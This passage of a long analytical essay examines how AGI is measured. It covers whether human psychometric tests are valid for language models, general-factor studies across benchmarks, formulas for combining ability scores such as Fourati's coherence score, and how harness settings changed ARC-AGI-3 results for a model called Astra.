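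The contract supports both sides. For several years a great deal of money depended on a disputed word, and then the two companies agreed to terms that relied on it much less. When a law or contract uses "AGI", someone has to define it and say who decides. That is a good reason to define it carefully, but it doesn't make AGI a good research goal.

### The choices behind a verdict on Astra

Most of the disagreement about Astra comes from choices people make before they look at its results. They choose which tests to include, and a list weighted towards mathematics and computer use favours Astra far more than one that tests memory across sessions or operating a robot in a kitchen. They also choose whether to average the scores, which lets excellent mathematics make up for having no long-term memory, or to require a minimum in every ability.

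Each scheme must also specify what it grades. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 points because of the software that carried its reasoning from one step to the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related complaint from outside researchers, who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. If they are right, the scores partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote the prompts, and a user with ordinary prompts would have a less capable system than the one tested.

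## Whether tests of human abilities measure the same thing in machines

Most of the grades discussed so far treat a score on some task as evidence of a broader ability. A century of data supports that inference for people. Pattern puzzles have no practical use, but a person who solves many of them will probably also handle unfamiliar problems well at school or work. The inference needs separate evidence when Astra solves the same puzzles, because whatever lets a model solve them may not help it with anything else.

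### The case for borrowing

Humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so any list of its abilities has to start with people. Psychologists have already built tests that try to isolate one mental ability at a time. These tests come with norms, the score distributions of large groups of people, and *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) recommends comparing models' scores with human norms to track their progress.

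Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some human abilities won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack, so they offer their ten faculties as a practical starting point. Each test still has to measure the faculty it is named after.

Whether a test measures the same ability in machines as in humans matters more for some items than for others. A system earns four points towards the AGI score for transcribing speech, and a grader can test that ability directly by playing recordings to the system. Filling in the missing shapes in Raven's puzzles is not useful in itself, so the puzzles are informative only if performance on them reflects reasoning in general.

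### A memory test that stops working

In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it from memory. Most adults manage about seven. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) describes this as a common test of short-term memory and suggests that the size of a model's context window might be a rough equivalent of digit span. But the window holds the digits while the model answers, so the model can consult them at any point, which is more like copying from a page than remembering. A model with a very long window might repeat a thousand digits perfectly this way.

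A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers claim it measures. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) adopts a strict definition, under which the ability must exist and differences in it must cause differences in scores. Digit span, a test of how many digits someone can repeat from memory, plausibly meets this definition in people, because they can't look back at the digits and must hold them in mind. A model's score depends mostly on the length of its context window and how accurately it copies.

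Researchers can rarely observe the cause of a test score directly, so they look at correlations between tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that two tests of mathematics should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with a test of history (discriminant validity). If every test correlates equally with every other, a high mathematics score is no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

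Measurement invariance concerns whether the same score means the same thing in two groups. Sühr and colleagues express a test score as

score = *a* + *b* × ability + error,

where *b* is the test's loading on the ability. Invariance requires that people and models of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, so *a*, *b* and the spread of the errors must all match. Suppose that 0 stands for average working memory and 1 for one standard deviation above average, and that a person's digit span is 7 + 1 × ability. For models with long windows, the formula might be 1,000 + 0 × ability. Two models could then differ greatly in how well they keep track of a changing situation and still get the same score, and a tester who applied the human formula would place both 993 standard deviations above the average person.

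The numbers are invented, but the problem affects real results. GPT-4o scored above the 99.9th percentile on the working memory section of the Wechsler scale, which normally includes digit span.

A better test would keep only the tasks that the context window doesn't make trivial. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tried this in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, using a game in which a player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The game normally tests both remembering information and using it, but they gave each model a full record of its moves, so it only had to use the information. Eleven people averaged 0.900 out of 1 from memory and 0.981 with a record, so forgetting accounted for most of their lost points. Several of the ten models scored near zero on the hardest picture version even with the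 record.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use information they already have. Their data also fit another explanation, that models misread the pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when a text description accompanied the picture, so it could evidently use the information once it had read it correctly. The errors support both explanations. Weaker models more often chose boxes that didn't exist, a sign of misreading, while stronger ones more often reopened boxes they should have ruled out.

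### What people and models find hard

If a test measures the same ability in two groups, the versions that are hard for one group should usually be hard for the other. Haznitrama and colleagues checked this across their versions of the box game, Raven's puzzles and card sorting. The order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correlated with the human order at 0.72 and 0.79, about as closely as two people typically agree with each other. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. Models generally did better with text than with pictures. On Raven's puzzles, people did better with pictures (about 81% correct) than with symbols in text (44%), although the two formats used different puzzles and only nine people tried the text version.

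The answer format also affected which model scored higher. On the text puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54% when choosing from eight options, but GPT-5 led by 60.5% to 38.5% when the models had to write the answer themselves. A grader who used only one format could therefore report either model as the better reasoner, depending on the format chosen.

*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compares results from more than 80 models and reports that abilities people regard as similar, such as text reasoning and common-sense reasoning, don't necessarily go together in models. This is a reason to distrust grouping several skills under one heading, since a model may have one without the others.

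### Questionnaires

The clearest failures of invariance come from personality tests. One widely used questionnaire asks people how much they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the answers had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, the trait the item is meant to reflect. Sühr and colleagues put the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times and got a loading of 0.25. Squaring each loading gives the share of variation in the answers that open-mindedness accounted for, which was about 36% for people and 6% for GPT-4.

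They treated repeated runs of one model as a population, which they admit is disputable. But other set-ups have also failed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points. The five personality traits didn't emerge from the answers, even where the usual consistency check gave good results. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes more generally that either models lack personality in the human sense or the tests don't measure it in them.

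Average scores can hide the fact that a model gives the same answer to every item. Suppose a model always answers 4 out of 5. Scorers reverse the items that describe the opposite of a trait, so a 4 on those items counts as 2. If half the items are reversed, the model's average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like a typical person.

A questionnaire could still be useful if it predicted behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and some of the correlations were negative. Scores also varied with the language of the test. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), scores in other languages differed from the English ones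 by between 5% and 20.2% in 43 of 112 categories.

These results cast doubt on measuring a model's propensities by asking it about itself, because a model can falsely describe itself as, for example, inventive. They have less bearing on the AGI score or the ten faculties, which rely on tasks with right answers, such as logic puzzles, that a model can't solve just by agreeing with a statement.

### A general factor across models

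Researchers can also apply factor analysis to AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy as mathematical, not cognitive. In the first such study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Their sample was small, and Kearns notes that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

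Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

The study used 12 tests chosen to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. A statistical model with these four abilities produced negative variances, which are impossible. The model that was accepted instead had a general factor and only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading. The correlations between individual tests help to explain why. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, was classed as fluid reasoning along with a set of elementary mathematics problems, but the two correlated at only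 0.45. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was classed as reading. Human abilities may group differently in language models, or HellaSwag may have been classed under the wrong ability. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it has no scores from people on the same tests.

Later studies have mostly found a strong general factor too. The most recent, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used leaderboard results from July 2026.

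| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (of shared variance only) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests and slightly different methods. Zhu also counts one model at several reasoning settings as several entries. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the largest factor at almost 70% but keeps up to three factors, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single factor on Hugging Face's leaderboards. In people, the largest factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

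David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. Four models can yield at most three components, so the largest would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and Zhu's much larger and more recent sample shows no such drop.

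### Size, date and what is left over

If researchers tested children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. This would happen even if the fast runners among the ten-year-olds were no better at arithmetic than the slow ones. Language models differ in size, training compute and release date, and these differences could produce a general factor in their test scores in the same way.

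If every test correlated at 0.85 with model size, and size were all the tests had in common, any two tests would correlate at about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85), almost exactly the average Ilić and Gignac found. But their general factor correlated at only 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. A link that weak would, on its own, produce correlations between tests of at most 0.29. Parameter counts therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though they don't measure the amount or quality of training data.

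Kearns tested this more directly on 19 reasoning and language tasks. Controlling for parameter count reduced their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies rarely publish parameter counts for their leading models, so Zhu used release dates, which predicted about half of the variation in the largest factor. Removing the date trend reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Much of the general factor remains after both corrections. It could reflect better training data and methods, or some shared process that helps with every task. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, just as they can't show what *g* is in people.

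The number of factors also depends on how the analyst scales the scores, and neither of the two scales Kearns used is obviously the right one. In the raw data, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%, even before any correction for size.

A strong general factor means that a model's results on some benchmarks help to predict its results on others, which is the main justification for a capability index. But a single number may lose some of this predictive information. Zhu withheld each of four benchmarks based on paid work or practical tasks and tried to predict it from the other eleven. Three factors predicted slightly better than one with the simple linear methods that worked best, but one factor did better with more flexible methods.

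Factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test of long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything. The general factor would look just as strong as if the gap didn't exist. A general factor also doesn't show how close any model is to a person in ability, since a group of very weak systems could have one too.

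Sühr and colleagues add that nobody knows what population these studies describe. A leaderboard may list 4,500 models that developers adapted from a few originals, and Kearns notes that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests. But researchers can experiment on models in ways they can't on people. For example, they could shorten a model's context window and see whether its digit span falls while its reasoning stays the same. Such experiments would be better evidence of what a test measures than more correlations.

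### Psychologists' doubts about CHC

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the "most empirically validated model of human intelligence", but refer readers to two 2019 papers on its limitations, one by John Wasserman and one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Canivez and Youngstrom mainly object that on many tests built around CHC, the general factor accounts for most of what the scores reliably measure, so scores for the separate broad abilities add too little to support the conclusions clinicians draw from them.

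Defenders can cite evidence such as McGrew's analysis of 46 tests, which found ten broad groupings as well as *g*. Critics can accept that these groupings exist and still doubt that they are much use once a person's general score is known. The list of broad abilities keeps growing, and Ilić and Gignac consider only seven of them dominant, so a score based on ten reflects a choice by its designers.

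The AGI score drops the general factor and keeps the broad abilities, the part of the theory that Canivez and Youngstrom think adds least. But separate scores add little in people largely because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, and a general score would not show that gap. CHC could therefore exaggerate the importance of broad abilities in people and still provide a useful checklist for machines. Each item would then have to be justified as something reasonable to expect of a general intelligence. Robert Sternberg's older complaint, that intelligence research favours analytical reasoning over creative and practical ability, would still apply.

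### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that no list of skills can measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data.

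Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Ilić and Gignac have a related concern that language models may be showing what they have learned from their training data, as a student does in an exam, rather than a capacity to solve new problems. They therefore call their general factor "ability" instead of "intelligence".

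Chollet's definition is attractive but hard to apply. A language model may have read the rules of thousands of card games, and its developer rarely says exactly what was in the training data. A higher score on ARC puzzles may mean that the model learns faster or that it has practised on similar puzzles. The percentage of puzzles solved also measures skill rather than efficiency unless testers account for that practice. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring efficiency by counting the actions a player needs.

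The schemes based on human abilities include learning among the abilities they list. The AGI score gives ten points to on-the-spot reasoning and ten to storing new information. Burnell and colleagues include learning as one of the ten faculties in their profile, and they count Chollet's work among the earlier efforts that cover too little of human cognition. Aguilera Briones thinks the two approaches measure different quantities, so neither can be used to estimate the other.

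The two approaches can produce very different ratings. A system with enormous knowledge that could neither reason about new problems nor remember anything new might still get an AGI score of 80%, but Chollet would regard it as barely intelligent. A bright ten-year-old who learns new games quickly would lose many of the points for mathematics, science and history. That would be a strange result for a measure of intelligence itself, but Hendrycks and colleagues can accept it because their standard is an educated adult, who has already done the learning.

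## How uneven scores are combined into one number

Even if every test measured the right ability, a grader combining the scores into one total would still have to decide how much strengths can make up for weaknesses, which is called the total's compensability. A plain average is fully compensatory, so a model that gains ten points in mathematics and loses ten in memory keeps the same total. If the total is the lowest score, strengths can't compensate at all, and only progress on the weakest ability raises the total.

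### Weights in a plain average

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten scores, each out of 10 points. Rescaled to 100, the scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their average is 57. The 0 is for storing long-term memories and the 30 is for speed.

If memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would get 51%. If speed were left out and the other nine abilities counted equally, it would get 60%. If each ability could count for anything from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total could range from 43.5% to 70.5%. All of these weightings are defensible. However, no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities.

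Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that equal weights also don't give abilities equal influence. An ability does more to separate models' totals when their scores on it differ widely. GPT-4 and GPT-5 had identical scores for storage, retrieval and speed, so these abilities, which carry 30% of the weight, contributed nothing to the gap between the two totals. Reynolds distinguishes compensability from commensurability, which is whether equal gains on different scales mean the same thing. Scoring both mathematics and vision out of 100 doesn't show that a ten-point gain in each represents the same amount of improvement.

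### Fourati's sliding scale

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (October 2025), Fares Fourati of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology proposed a stricter way to calculate the total. Fourati argues that a severe weakness should limit the total however strong the other abilities are, because mental abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting storage. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, but they still add up the scores.

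Fourati uses the generalized mean, a family of averages controlled by an exponent *p*. To calculate it, raise each score to the power *p*, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/*p*. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. At *p* = 0 it would divide by zero, so its limit as *p* approaches zero is used instead. This limit is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* over all scores. Lower values of *p* penalise unevenness more, as two invented systems with two scores each show.

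| Exponent | Type of mean | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric | 50 | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 50 | 18 |
| Towards minus infinity | Lowest score | 50 | 10 |

Fourati doesn't pick one exponent. The proposed total is the average height of the curve M(*p*) between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1:

coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

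Fourati calls this the area under the curve, or AUC. A system with equal scores on everything has a flat curve and loses nothing, while an uneven system's curve drops as *p* falls. The paper reports these results:

| | Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric (*p* = 0) | *p* = −0.5 | Harmonic (*p* = −1) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

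The 58 comes from the uncorrected profile, and the corrected profile gives a coherence score of about 23%. The paper's text also describes GPT-5's geometric mean as near zero, while its table gives 16. The table is right if the calculation replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage as the paper's appendix describes.

The score also depends on the range of exponents. Nearly all of GPT-5's 24% comes from values of *p* above zero, because its curve falls almost to zero soon after *p* turns negative. Averaging the same profile from 0 to 1 would give about 46%, and averaging it from −2 to 1 would give about 16%. Fourati argues for stopping at −1 because stricter means are too insensitive to progress on anything but the weakest ability. That is a sensible reason to limit the range, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be −1 rather than a nearby value.

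### The trouble with zero

Any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small number, or floor. The paper sets it at 0.000001 without making the scale clear. The main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, but the appendix uses scores from 0 to 1, on which the same floor corresponds to 0.0001 out of 100. Only the second reading produces the 16 in the table. For GPT-5's corrected profile, the choice of floor has these effects:

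| Floor, out of 100 | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.0001 | 15 | 23 |
| 1 | 39 | 36 |

No memory test could distinguish a score of 0.000001 from one of 0.0001, yet the geometric mean differs by half depending on which is used as the floor. Averaging over *p* has the advantage of making the coherence score steadier between those two floors. But the coherence score rises by 13 points if the floor is 1, even though 1 is still a very low memory score.

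The steepness near zero also makes some improvements count far more than others. Fourati imagines a future model that matches GPT-5 except that its storage score rises from 0% to 30%. On the corrected profile, this would raise the plain average from 57% to 60% and the coherence score from 23% to about 54%. Most of that increase would come from the first 10% of storage, which alone would take the coherence score to about 48%. A model with perfect scores on the other nine abilities and zero for storage would have a plain average of 90% but a coherence score of only 38%, so GPT-5 could gain more coherence from that first 10% of storage than from perfecting everything else.

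A geometric mean works by proportions, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100. This requires a score of zero to mean that the ability is absent, but GPT-5 may have some of the ability and still earn none of the available points on these tests. Such a heavy penalty for a zero would be reasonable if a system with no lasting memory were almost useless and one with a little were much better.

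*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a weighted geometric mean for a different set of abilities and accepts that a zero on any of them makes the total zero. It recommends setting the lower reference point on most scales at the level of an existing system, such as a well-tuned language model. A new system that was no better than that model on one scale could then get a total of zero even if it was useful for many things.

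The problem gets worse as graders divide abilities more finely. Fourati also applies geometric means within each of the ten abilities and concludes that 24% is an upper bound for GPT-5. Its reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it failed the card-sorting test, which is worth a tenth of that score. Its hearing score falls from 60% to about 1%, even though it earned full marks for transcribing speech. With enough subdivisions, most people would also score zero on at least one.

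Penalising low scores also risks counting a weakness twice. GPT-5's poor vision probably lowered its scores for reasoning and speed as well, and a formula that penalises the low vision score would reduce the total further for the same weakness. The dependence between abilities therefore doesn't, by itself, justify a harsher formula.

### The test on seventeen benchmarks

Fourati's formula can be applied to any set of scores, not only scores for the ten human abilities. The paper's second example uses 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's late 2025 evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, covering science, mathematics, coding, images and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro gets a coherence score of 67%. The means below are calculated from the published benchmark scores.

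| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean but loses on the geometric mean. It loses mainly because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, on which it scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric mean as well, by 46 to 43. The 3.5% would matter to someone choosing a model to operate a computer, but might not to someone who needs one to answer questions about documents.

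The example shows that stricter averaging can reveal differences that a plain average hides. It doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was two-thirds of the way to AGI, or nearly three times as general as GPT-5. The paper acknowledges that a total describes progress towards AGI only if the tests cover all the essential abilities. None of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers things from one session to the next, so the formula can't penalise that weakness, even though a zero for it did most to lower GPT-5's score.

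### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati also compares these scores with results on other benchmarks. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 at its "High" setting scored about 10%, both closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to its 58%. GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is likewise close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Fourati takes this as evidence that the coherence score better reflects an ability to work across different kinds of problem.

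But percentages from different tests can differ even when the tests measure the same thing, because designers choose how hard each test is. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from the same organisation, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on the first and 30.2% on the second at the same setting. A coherence score close to one of those results would be far from the other. ARC-AGI-2 also mainly tests reasoning, which is one of the ten abilities in GPT-5's profile. The two scores differ even within Fourati's paper, where Gemini 3 Pro has a coherence score of 67% on the 17 benchmarks but scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, one of those benchmarks.

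Later results suggest that the comparison depended on when it was made. ARC Prize reported that the winner of its 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% at its highest setting. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning contest score of 91.25% that December, with four teams above 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available model and only four graphics chips.

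No ten-ability profile has been published for these systems, so nobody can calculate their coherence scores. But with the floor used in the paper's table, any system that still scored zero for memory storage would have a coherence score of at most 38%. A system could therefore do extremely well on ARC-AGI-2 and still have a low coherence score.

Two models are far too few to show whether the coherence score or the plain average better predicts performance on tasks outside the profile. A fairer test would use the profiles of many models.

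### Which total suits which purpose

A system with full marks on every ability scores 100% under all of these means, so the choice of formula doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It affects only how close to AGI other systems appear. GPT-5 could be described as 57%, 23% or 0% of the way there, depending on the formula.

A plain average is the best of these totals for tracking progress over time. Anyone can check it by hand, and a ten-point gain on one ability always adds one point to the total, so changes are easy to trace. Khoja's forecast that a model will pass 95% by a certain year needs a measure like this. Reynolds also accepts that a weighted sum can be a suitable description. It is much less suitable for deciding whether to rely on a system, because it can hide a failure that matters for the job.

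The weakest ability should dominate the combined score when a task needs every ability on the list. For example, an assistant that manages a project for months can't make up for forgetting decisions by being better at algebra. Even then, setting a separate minimum for each necessary ability is usually better than using a geometric mean, which still lets strengths partly offset weaknesses and also penalises weaknesses irrelevant to the task.

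Reynolds gives an invented example of a law firm that will accept defects in no more than 3% of the research memos its lawyers have checked. The firm tests an AI tool on 200 memos about termination clauses and 200 about reasonable notice. After review, one termination memo (0.5%) and 18 notice memos (9%) are defective, so the firm should use the tool only for termination clauses. If it averaged the two rates equally, the result would be 4.75%, and it might reject both uses. If nine in ten requests concerned termination clauses and it weighted the average accordingly, the result would be 1.35%, and it might approve both.

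Publishing no total, as Burnell and colleagues propose, makes most sense when a report's writers don't know how readers will use it. Readers can't recover a profile from a total. Fourati could propose a different formula for combining GPT-5's scores only because Hendrycks and colleagues had published all ten.

Even a profile can hide changes on individual questions. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in a model's overall score was less than one percentage point, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The average change on individual questions had a median of nearly seven points. A company that relies on a model for particular kinds of question would need those individual results before switching to another version.

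## Grading the model alone or the system with its tools

People usually use a language model through software that gives it instructions, decides what it can remember and may let it search the web. Changing that software can raise a score more than switching to a newer model. A grader therefore has to decide whether a score should describe the model or the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that search and similar aids hide gaps in a model's abilities. Burnell and colleagues expect that separating a model from those aids will become impractical.

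### Between a model and a product

A bare model turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output and keeps nothing afterwards. The harness around it puts the developer's instructions ahead of the user's question, passes the model's requests to a search engine or to a program that runs code, and may save notes in files for a later session. Some harnesses also call other models.

The harness also controls what input the model gets at each step of a long task. Reasoning models write out private working before they answer, and the harness can return it to the model at the next step or discard it. If the task no longer fits in the context window, the harness can delete the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which is called compaction.

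The boundary between model and harness moves over time. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of games without instructions, gives step-by-step reasoning as an example. Outside researchers first added it to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to keep moving into models. When one does, the grade for the model alone rises, even if users already had the same ability through separate software.

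### The case for the model alone

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where an AI system's strengths hide a weakness. Those strengths often come from the harness. One of their examples is the long context window. Programmers load an entire codebase into it so that the model seems to know the project, although it has learned nothing that it will keep. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

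Their other example is web search, which hides two problems. A model may be unable to recall reliably what it learned in training, and it may have no lasting record of its interactions with a user. Searching makes up for the first problem but does little for the second, since private conversations aren't on the web. Someone who sees only the finished answers could easily overestimate how close the system is to AGI.

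Hendrycks and colleagues accept added parts in principle, and suggest that a genuine long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. They object to workarounds that fail when the task gets longer or harder, but such failure is a matter of degree. People also write things down because their memories are unreliable, and we don't consider that cheating. Nor did Hendrycks and colleagues grade a wholly bare model, since GPT-5 scored 57% in a mode that chose how long to think.

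A more practical reason to limit the harness is to make comparisons fairer. If every company uses its own software, a ranking of models partly reflects the skill of each company's engineers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper compares the ideal test to a person walking into a testing centre for the first time, with no briefing on strategy. ARC Prize gives every model on its official leaderboard the same short instructions.

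### The case for the whole system

Burnell and colleagues reply that graders often can't find out what is inside a product, and that even if they could, the parts may not be separable. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding product. OpenAI reports that the new model and harness together complete a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, but readers can't tell how much of the speedup comes from Astra. Even ARC Prize's official test can't guarantee that it measures a model without tools, because a company might run tools on its own servers before returning an answer.

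Users may also learn little from a model-only grade about what they will get. If a product always has search, they never experience the error rate measured without it. Burnell and colleagues add that psychologists test the whole person, even though the human brain also has specialised parts.

Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach awkwardly makes the same model seem more intelligent when someone improves its harness. This is like deciding that a person has become cleverer because they picked up a calculator. Because tools can also change what a test measures, Burnell and colleagues want graders to consider them separately for each test. At a minimum, they require that people in the human baseline have the same tools as the AI system.

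Haznitrama and colleagues' box-opening game met this requirement because they tested people both with and without the record of past moves that the models had. People scored higher with the record, so comparing the models only with people relying on memory would have overstated how well the models did relative to people.

The rule is harder to apply when people already have what the harness supplies. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and no tester would call that memory a tool, but whether a model remembers its earlier reasoning depends on a setting.

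### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much such a setting can matter. Each of its games is a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize made 25 games public. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition.

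The score rewards a player for finishing levels in few actions. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and took roughly the median number of actions among those who finished a level as that level's baseline. A system's score on the level is

(baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15.

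Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A system finishes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 64% and 25%, so its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 25) ÷ 15, or about 20%. A system that finished all five levels but took 40 actions on each would get 25%. A total of 63% could therefore mean that a system failed many levels, or that it finished every level with about a quarter more actions than the baseline.

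A score of 100% is also well above a typical person's. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for an hour or simulate a thousand moves between two real ones without lowering its score, although its costs go up. The scoring therefore favours any harness that helps a model do more work before it acts.

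### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games in two ways. Its standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize repeated both tests at six levels of reasoning effort, with these scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
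|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

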